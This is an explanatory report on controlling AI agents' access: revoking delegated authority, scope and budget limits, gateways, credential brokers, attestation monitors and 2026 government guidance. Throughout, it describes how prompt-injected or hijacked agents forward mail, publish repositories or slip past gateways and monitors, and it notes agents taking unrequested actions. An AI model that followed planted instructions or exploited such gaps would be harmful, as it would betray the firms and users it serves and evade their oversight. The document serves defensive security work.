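Cutting off the main agent may not stop the agents it delegated work to. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that cancelling a run in widely used agent frameworks does not reliably stop actions already under way.

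Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example of a task that can continue remotely after it appears to have stopped locally. An agent places a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the queue has already accepted the job, so a remote worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

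Zhu and Wang's remedy starts with a central record that ends the old authority, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each provider then installs a "fence", a check that rejects any later action based on that authority. The operator also has to account for messages in transit, because two providers could both report empty queues while a job is moving between them. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and no timeout can change it to success. In a small test suite, late actions got through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that ended the authority centrally without a fence. Two runs that ended the authority centrally and used a fence rejected them. The suite involved no outside provider, and the method cannot certify a provider that offers no way to check its state.

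*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses a simpler method, heartbeat-bound credentials. A helper's credential works only while its supervisor keeps supplying recent proof that the supervisor is running. If the supervisor stops, the helper can continue only until the last proof expires. This does not protect against a hijacked supervisor that is still running, and a supervisor that crashes will also stop legitimate helpers.

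Withdrawing access from every helper agent can disrupt unrelated work. Suppose the invoice agent and a travel-expenses agent both use the firm's currency-conversion agent, which uses another agent to look up exchange rates. If the firm withdraws the invoice agent's delegation and revokes everything below it, the expenses agent loses its currency converter too. But a revocation limited to the firm's own systems may leave the rate-lookup agent's access in place if that agent belongs to another company.

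Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing a single link. They treat the delegations as a graph and calculate which agents have no other route back to a trusted source of authority:

agents to revoke = agents with a valid route before the link is cut − agents with a valid route afterwards

In the example, cutting only the link from the invoice agent to the currency converter removes no agent's authority, because the converter still has a valid route through the expenses agent. If the firm cuts both links, the converter and the rate-lookup agent lose their authority. The firm has to calculate the effect of the two cuts together. If it calculated them separately, each calculation would leave the other route in place, and the firm would wrongly find that no agent loses authority. In random graphs, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in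 about 21% of nearly 40,000 sampled batches of cuts.

Each organisation signs the links it creates or accepts, so another service can verify who has lost authority without asking a central server. Checking took less than half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. The researchers also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from test workflows built with LangGraph. Revoking everything below the cut link gave the right answer in only 35.7% of them, and revoking only within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. VERA was right every time because its own rule defined the right answer. The workflows were controlled tests, so the percentages do not show how common these errors are in firms.

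VERA treats any one valid authorisation as enough, which would be wrong for an agent that needs two approvals. It would also be unsuitable if the attacker had compromised the currency converter itself, because the converter should then lose all its access, including what it got from the expenses agent. VERA determines who should lose access but does not notify services, and a service that has not yet received the revocation will continue to accept the agent. Parakhin cites the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation remains "largely unsolved" for chains in which agents narrow credentials and pass them on without contacting the issuer.

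### How fast companies say they can revoke access

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives in six countries. 26% estimated that their company could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 5% said they could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all. Okta also reports that 55% could revoke access within hours, but it is unclear whether this includes the 26%. The remaining companies, which gave a slower answer or none, make up 40% of the total if it does and 14% if it does not.

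Among companies that rated their own controls as advanced, 50% said they could revoke access within minutes. Comparing them with other companies is partly circular, because the survey's definition of "advanced" included automated, real-time access controls. It is more informative that the other half did not report revoking access that quickly, despite claiming to have such controls.

Okta sells software for managing agents' identities and recommends it in the report, so it benefits if companies worry about slow revocation. The report also relies on executives' answers rather than timed revocations. An executive may consider the job done when an administrator revokes the refresh token, although an access token could work for another 90 minutes. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, and a company can't revoke access it doesn't know about.

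### Automatic shut-off or a human decision

Waiting for a person to respond delays containment by minutes, or by hours if nobody is on duty. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that systems of many agents may overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene.

Revoking access immediately can disrupt legitimate work if the alarm is false. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* warns that if a revocation event occurs while its software is collecting a customer's account data, the whole operation fails. An invoice agent stopped mid-task might have saved a file without acknowledging the invoice, or sent the acknowledgement without recording it. Someone would have to check which steps it had completed before restarting it, or suppliers might get duplicate acknowledgements.

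In the fleet of 5,000 agents with one real hijacking a month, the firm had about 150 false alarms for each true one. Automatic shut-off is worthwhile there only if stopping the hijacked agent immediately prevents more harm than 150 mistaken stops cause. If each mistaken stop takes half an hour to fix, they add 75 hours of work per hijacking. Preventing the loss of a production database would easily justify that work, but preventing a few invoices from being forwarded might not.

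As a milder response, the firm could automatically hold the invoice agent's outgoing mail for ten minutes while the agent continues to read and file invoices. A mistake would then cause only a short delay, and an analyst would have time to check the messages before they left. She could deactivate the application if necessary, since deactivation preserves its settings and is easy to reverse. Replacing a shared key is better left to a person because it may break every other program that uses the key.

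An attacker could also trigger shut-offs on purpose. Account lockouts already have this weakness, because anyone who enters enough wrong passwords can lock out the real user. Someone who wanted to delay a firm's payments could email the invoice agent an obvious prompt injection, or use a honey token stolen from its server. The firm can make this harder by reacting to what the agent does instead of what it receives, because anyone can send it hostile text, but only a successful hijacking would make it forward mail to a stranger. A cap on how many agents the system may stop in an hour without human approval would limit the disruption, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on many agents at once.

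The firm faces a similar choice when it cannot reach the revocation service. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a broker that carries out actions for agents and refuses the most consequential ones if it cannot get fresh revocation data. An attacker who interrupted the connection could stop important work but could not use the interruption to carry out those actions with a revoked credential.

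## Limits that hold before anyone notices

Revoking access helps only after a person or program has noticed the misuse. Limits set in advance lower the ceiling C or the rate r in the damage formula, so they reduce the harm even when detection takes three weeks.

Whether a limit holds depends on where it applies. A thief who copies the invoice agent's token sends requests straight to the mail service, so a rule inside the agent's program can't block them. A hijacked agent's requests do go through that program, but they pass any check of identity or location.

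| Control | Copied credential used elsewhere | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Confines the thief to that scope | Confines the agent to that scope, but not to its task |
| Short life | Ends access at expiry, unless the thief can renew it | Little effect, because the agent renews as usual |
| Hardware-bound key | Stops use on another machine | No effect on requests from the right machine |
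| Broker that makes the call | Leaves no service credential on the agent's server to copy | Blocks only the calls that the broker's rules exclude |
| Cap on rate or total | Works if the service or a broker does the counting | Works, up to the cap |
| Deletion lock | Stops deletion, unless the credential can remove the lock | The same |
| Human approval | Works if the service or a broker requires it | Works if the person recognises a harmful request |

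### Scope, lifetime, caps and locks

The simplest way to narrow the invoice agent's scope is to give it less to read. If suppliers wrote to a separate invoice mailbox, and the agent's credential opened only that mailbox, a thief could not use the credential to read the employee's salary letters, and neither could an agent following a planted instruction. Zhou and Zhang treat such choices as part of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. In their example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on a local machine, or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Even if the upload needs every permission the agent requests, the agent can prepare the report without it.

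A short token lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman's article for the security training organisation SANS, proposes tokens that last as little as 60 seconds. At the Storm-3168 rate, a thief could still make about 14 deletions in that time, but could not get through 100 targets. Short lifetimes do less against hijacking, because a hijacked agent's program fetches another token when the old one expires. Expiry helps more if the permission ends when the work does. One of the 39 papers surveyed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the agent completes the subtask that needed it. Under that system, an agent hijacked after saving the last invoice would have no write access to misuse.

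Caps on the total number of actions matter most when nobody notices for weeks. METR, for example, could not set a spending limit on its stolen key. If the mail service accepted at most 50 messages a day to outside addresses from the invoice agent, a hijacked agent that forwarded stolen messages one by one could send at most 1,050 of the mailbox's 20,000 messages in three weeks. But one email can hold the contents of 40 others, so the firm would also have to cap the size of messages or the number the agent may open. Any cap also has to be high enough for busy days, so on other days an attacker can use the spare capacity.

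Caps can also fail when several agents share a task. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which an agent allowed to buy one item passes the job to two helpers, each allowed to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. A retry can also buy a second item if the original order went through but the confirmation got lost. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which a helper must reserve the item before ordering it. Checking and reserving happen in one step, so two helpers cannot both reserve it. The order also keeps one identifier across retries, so the seller can recognise a repeat. Conventional software already works this way, but an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching tools, and its new request may no longer carry the old identifier.

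Locks prevent deletion whatever the cause, and they saved some of the victim's data in the Storm-3168 attack. A lock is of little use if the agent's own account can remove it, and it does not stop anyone from copying the data. Where locks would get in the way of normal work, a firm can make changes reversible instead, though this does not work for a sent email. Rashidi's survey includes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into units the system can undo, and the sandbox's designers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded.

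### The right machine with the wrong instruction

A defence that works well against theft may do nothing against hijacking, and hardware binding is the clearest example. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator adapts passkeys, the sign-in keys often kept in secure hardware on phones and laptops. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key for each service inside the machine's security chip, and nobody can copy the key out. When the agent needs a service, the authenticator signs a fresh challenge from it, and the service issues a short-lived access token that works only with further proof of access to the same key.

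Suppose the firm installs this on the invoice agent's server. A thief copies the access token to his laptop and sends it to the mail service, which requires proof of the key. He cannot provide that proof without the chip, so the service rejects his request.

Now suppose the agent follows the hidden text in the supplier's email and starts forwarding messages about bank details, without anyone stealing a credential. The requests come from the right server and go to the genuine mail service. The authenticator confirms that the agent may read and send mail and signs the requests, so the attacker receives the messages.

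Ganesan accepts that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse any service the agent may use. The design does block one kind of injection, in which planted text sends the agent to an imitation of a service such as mail. The authenticator has no key for the imitation's address. The model can't affect this check, because the program that launches the agent and owns its network connections identifies the service to the authenticator.

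Ganesan relies on a mandate to limit the remaining misuse. The mandate is a statement, signed with the user's own passkey, that lists the services, actions and resources the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. An agent can pass on only part of its own mandate. In the 2025 GitHub incident, a planted issue led an agent to publish private repositories. Ganesan judges that a mandate limited to named repositories would have contained the damage.

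Malware on the agent's server could request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator rejects requests from programs it did not launch, but it relies on ordinary software to identify them, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat that check. Ganesan has not built a full version, so these claims are based on the design, not on measurements. Dantuluri and Sundi tested a related binding, in which a token works only alongside the verified identity of one running program. Their system rejected a stolen token on its own but accepted it from an attacker who could also present the victim program's identity.

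### How authority narrows in *Bounded Agents*

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) assumes that an attacker may fully control one agent in a chain of delegation, and proposes a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway holds a signed record of what each agent may do and a history of the actions taken so far in the session, neither of which the model can change.

An agent's scope has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the gateway must not allow within one session. When an agent passes work to a helper, the gateway combines the agent's scope with the scope set for the helper's role:

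S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The helper receives only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition that appears in either. Security engineers call this attenuation. If the invoice agent may use the inbox, the invoice folder and an exchange-rate service, and the currency converter's role covers only the exchange-rate service, the converter can use only that service. A hijacked invoice agent cannot give it access to the inbox, because the gateway calculates the converter's permissions.

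Budgets narrow too. At the start of a session, the infrastructure sets ceilings on the length of the chain, total potential damage, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Each resource has a potential damage score from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage is to undo, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, an outside email 0.78, and a production database 0.88.

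A helper's default ceiling is 70% of its delegator's, and whatever the chain has already used counts against it. If the main agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used none of it, its helper starts with 0.70, too little to send an outside email. Suppose the helper edits the team document, which uses 0.40, and then passes work to a helper of its own. The second helper's ceiling is 0.49, of which 0.09 remains, so it cannot change even a calendar entry.

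Muruaga proves that an agent's reach never exceeds its delegator's. Reach here means the resources within an agent's scope whose scores fit its remaining budget:

reach(agent i) ⊆ reach(agent i − 1)

The proof works one handover at a time. The helper's resources are a subset of its delegator's, its ceiling is no higher, and the amount already spent is no lower, so any resource that fits the helper's budget also fits the delegator's. This result depends on the infrastructure scoring resources consistently and passing the amount already spent down the chain. A helper may have the same reach as its delegator if its role is no narrower and its ceiling no lower. The theorem compares agents along a single chain, so it does not by itself stop two helpers of the same agent from each using the same allowance, as in Zhou and Zhang's purchase.

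### How session history blocks combinations

An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files or to email outsiders, but doing both can amount to theft. The gateway therefore records each type of action in the session. If reading files and sending outside are a forbidden pair, the gateway refuses to send once the agent has read a file. An attacker might avoid that pair by having the agent read a file, write its contents somewhere else and send them through an internal channel, so the gateway can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more types of action.

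Before each action, the gateway also verifies the agent's identity, ties the request to the current task so that nobody can replay it in another, and compares it with a declaration of the task's purpose that the user or firm made at the start. If the action's score for likely impact exceeds a threshold, the gateway requires a single-use human approval for that exact action. It refuses the action if any check fails or if it cannot reach the audit log.

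Muruaga's second theorem states that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that:

- each forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types;
- the list of forbidden pairs includes such a pair for every outcome;
- the list stays the same throughout the session;
- the gateway decides on requests one at a time.

The proof is by contradiction. If a forbidden outcome occurred, both actions in some listed pair must have taken place. But the earlier action would already have been in the history when the gateway checked the later one, so the gateway would have refused it. This assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time. Otherwise, one helper could ask to read while another asked to send, and both requests could pass before either action entered the history. The theorem also does not cover combinations that the firm forgot to list.

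The invoice agent has to read mail and send acknowledgements to outsiders, the same pair of actions that a theft requires. Muruaga lets the declared purpose of a task lift the ban on a pair, but the theorem then no longer covers that pair. The firm would need finer distinctions between actions, such as giving the agent a tool that sends a fixed acknowledgement to known suppliers, and no tool for writing other outside mail. This would stop the forwarding attack even without a session history.

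A new session also begins with an empty history. A planted instruction could make the agent copy confidential text into the invoice folder today and send it tomorrow. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants, knowing the full design, and the only one that succeeded split the reading and sending between two sessions.

If the agent's program stores the mail token, a thief can copy it and call the mail service directly, bypassing the gateway. The gateway's history and budgets protect against theft only if the agent never holds a credential that works without the gateway.

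### What the tests of *Bounded Agents* found

Muruaga's tests do not depend on whether a model falls for an attack. In the AgentDojo tests, which used live agents, the agent made one legitimate tool call, and the test program then inserted the attacker's call as if the attacker controlled the model. For two other attack collections, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, a program checked whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's action, given the session so far.

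| Test | Kind of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive (200 tools) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy (200 tools) | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
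| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros are largely due to the rules, which forbade the combinations those attacks needed. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. The stealthy attacks that succeeded used two kinds of export tool that the test's classifier had labelled as writing instead of sending. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four used a pair missing from the list, and the other 14 took a harmful action of the same type as the user's task, such as planting a calendar event during a task that allowed writing.

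The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an injection, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. With simulated human approval, it fell by 8.6 points. This loss ranged from zero in travel planning to about 10 points in office work and banking and 13 points in Slack. On an idle laptop, the gateway took a median of 0.05 milliseconds to make a full decision, and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, excluding the network, the model and any wait for a real person's approval.

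Session history may not have been essential to these results. Muruaga also compared the gateway with Progent, which checks individual tool calls and their arguments against a policy. Progent, using hand-written policies, also stopped every attack, and its agents' task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher, a difference Muruaga treats as a tie. All the benchmarks are artificial, and the evaluation includes no working deployment.

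### Brokers that keep the credential

A credential broker stands between an agent and the services it uses. In the strict form, the broker keeps the credential and makes the call itself, so the agent receives only the result. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes one such system, SUDP, in which a custodian checks that the user approved a precisely described operation before carrying it out.

Hartman's Credential Broker for Agents is looser, because it gives the agent a short-lived token for each step. In Hartman's example, an agent reads measurements from a cloud service, queries a database, opens a support ticket and notifies staff. Instead of holding four long-lived credentials at once, the agent requests one token at a time, such as a 60-second token that can only read the measurements. The broker approves routine requests automatically, holds moderately risky ones until a person approves them,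 and requires a person to approve administrative or destructive ones on the spot with a second sign-in factor.

An attacker who hijacks the agent while it holds the first token can make it ask the broker for the database token, since querying the database is part of the agent's job. Hartman argues that such an attacker gets nothing beyond the first token, but that is true only of a thief who copies the token, and the thief could not even use it because the broker ties it to the agent's key. To stop a hijacked agent, the broker would have to recognise the request as suspicious from the agent's past behaviour or its description of what it needs, and a hijacked agent can write a plausible description. Hartman's proposal is an early draft for the internet standards body IETF, and he reports no tests.

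Dantuluri and Sundi built and tested their broker in about 160 lines of Python. It checks every tool call, and at each handover it issues a new short-lived token with narrower authority. The broker blocked all four threats they tested, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second. These results are good evidence that the code enforces its rules, but the researchers chose how much authority each simulated task needed. A firm would have to work that out for itself, and a hijacked agent could still misuse whatever authority its task allowed.

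Critics can object that a broker gathers scattered risks in one place. Hartman gives the example of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds a company's keys for many AI services. In March 2026, attackers compromised it and collected cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman blames the concentration of long-lived credentials and divides his broker into two parts. One approves or rejects requests but holds no credentials, and the other issues tokens only after a signed approval.

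This division would limit the damage from a leak in the deciding part, which holds no credentials. It would do less against an attacker who takes control of either part. With control of the issuing part, he could issue tokens without approval, and with control of the deciding part, he could approve requests from an agent he has also hijacked. A broker failure would also stop every agent that depends on it, unless the firm lets agents bypass the broker, which would remove the protection.

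### Attestation on a supercomputer

AEGIS, the monitor that Li and colleagues built for shared supercomputers, uses attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence of what a program is doing. Before a job starts, AEGIS draws up and signs a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes the task allows, and ties it to the job's number so that nobody can swap in a looser profile. A probe in the operating system then records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second, these records go to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the job down. For worse ones, it can remove file access, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials.

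The team tested AEGIS on one machine. Most of the sub-second detection delay came from waiting for the next report. The attacks began about halfway through a one-second reporting interval, so detection took half a second. Reporting ten times a second cut the delay to 0.05 seconds but raised the verifier's processing load from 0.04% to 0.44%.

Half a second can still be too long, because AEGIS acts after a violation. By the time it detected the attacks, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine. In three of the four attacks, this matched the amount sent in the team's simulation of the completed theft, so the attacker probably already had everything he wanted. An API key fits easily into 519 bytes. AEGIS can still protect a large dataset, which takes longer to send. It does not cover a thief who uses a copied credential on his own computer, because he runs nothing on the machine where the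 probe is installed.

### Tasks that are hard to specify

All these designs require someone to state what the agent may do, which is hard when the agent has to explore to find out what it will need. For such tasks, Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. The agent first gets limited access to explore, then makes a plan that fits its existing permissions, and asks the user separately for anything more. The invoice agent has to read mail even to explore, but it can do less with what it reads if it cannot send mail.

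A credential can also permit more than the policy it is meant to enforce. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But the credential it issues grants a general permission to send mail, so the mail service also accepts a message to Bob.

Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the survey assumes the policy's author is honest, and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy. Such mistakes seem to be common. One of the surveyed studies tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public GitHub code and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% had weaknesses, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted actions does not require its author to foresee every trick, but it blocks any useful action the author forgets to include.

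The list of forbidden combinations has the same weakness as Muruaga's scopes, which list what an agent may do. Three to nine forbidden pairs, along with up to eight longer sequences, were enough for each benchmark setting. But a firm has no published collection of its future attacks to check its own list against.

### Approval that becomes routine

Firms can leave the unclear cases to a person. If an agent must request approval before forwarding 40 messages to an unknown address, the accounts employee has a good chance of stopping a hijacked agent, provided she reads the request. In Ganesan's design, the request appears on the user's own device and shows exactly the action that her passkey will sign. The signature covers only that action, so neither the agent nor a thief can reuse it for another action.

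Requiring approval can produce too many requests. Muruaga suggests setting the approval threshold so that the "approval burden" stays below 15%. If that means the share of actions that need approval, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still produce almost 150 requests. Few people would read them all carefully. A review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, included in Rashidi's survey, found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Someone tired of the requests may switch them off, as in the Claude Code session that Elastic examined.

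Ganesan limits approvals to actions named in the mandate but leaves future user studies to test whether people review them properly. Zhou and Zhang propose grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The accounts employee could then approve acknowledgements to 30 named suppliers at once. That works well because she can check the list of names, but a planted action would be easier to miss in a longer, more varied request. The invoice agent could reasonably ask only before it writes to a new outside address, which should be rare enough for her to give each request some thought.

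### Harm within the permitted scope

Even careful limits allow some harmful actions that resemble the agent's normal work. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks got past Muruaga's gateway because they needed only one action, of a permitted type, on a permitted resource. Suppose the firm also lets its agent pay invoices, and a planted instruction changes a supplier's account number. The agent still uses the right tool, on a permitted service and within its budget. A narrower scope would not help unless it specified the account, and Muruaga leaves checks on individual values to other systems.

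Zhou and Zhang's survey includes some limits that work before anyone notices an attack. ToolFence checks where a sensitive value in a tool call came from. CaMeL separates planning from the processing of untrusted data and tracks how each value depends on others, so that a policy can restrict a value based on its origin. With either approach, a firm could require account numbers for payments to come from its supplier register rather than an email. An attacker who had already put a false number in the register would still get past this rule.

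Limits on actions work the same way when there is no attacker. A gateway or lock can stop an agent that decides on its own to delete messages it cannot classify. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and finds that none of the surveyed papers on access control deals with this problem. An agent that was only supposed to add invoices to a folder may reorganise it without exceeding its write permission.

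### Official guidance in 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most direct official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency and a co-author, announced its release on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations to assess their use of agents and to avoid "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

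Taken literally, this would rule out an invoice agent with access to the employee's whole mailbox. An agent confined to a separate invoice mailbox would be easier to defend, though bank details are sensitive too. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, describes the advice as a progressive approach that starts with lower-risk tasks. Unlike the sentence in the guide's introduction, that wording leaves room for riskier uses later.

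The agencies call for strict least privilege and illustrate the danger of broad access with a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. The agencies also warn against static keys, keys shared between agents, and permission checks only at start-up. If a system checks permissions once and stores the result, an attacker can keep using an old approval.

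The guide is not binding. The agencies "strongly recommend" its measures and ask organisations to fit them into their existing security model. A regulator, customer or insurer could require a firm to follow it, but the obligation would come from the regulation or contract.

NIST, the American standards agency, is at an earlier stage. It took comments from 5 February to 2 April on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which it calls a recommendation. In its announcement, NIST (2026) asks organisations how they use agents, which standards they apply, how they identify, authorise and audit agents, and which controls they use against prompt injection. Hartman notes that his design uses technologies NIST is considering in the paper, though this does not mean NIST has endorsed the design.

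*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November, says the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still accepts new ones. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". NIST has not yet settled the project's scope or decided whether to build a demonstration, so the project has not produced a standard for agents that a firm could follow.
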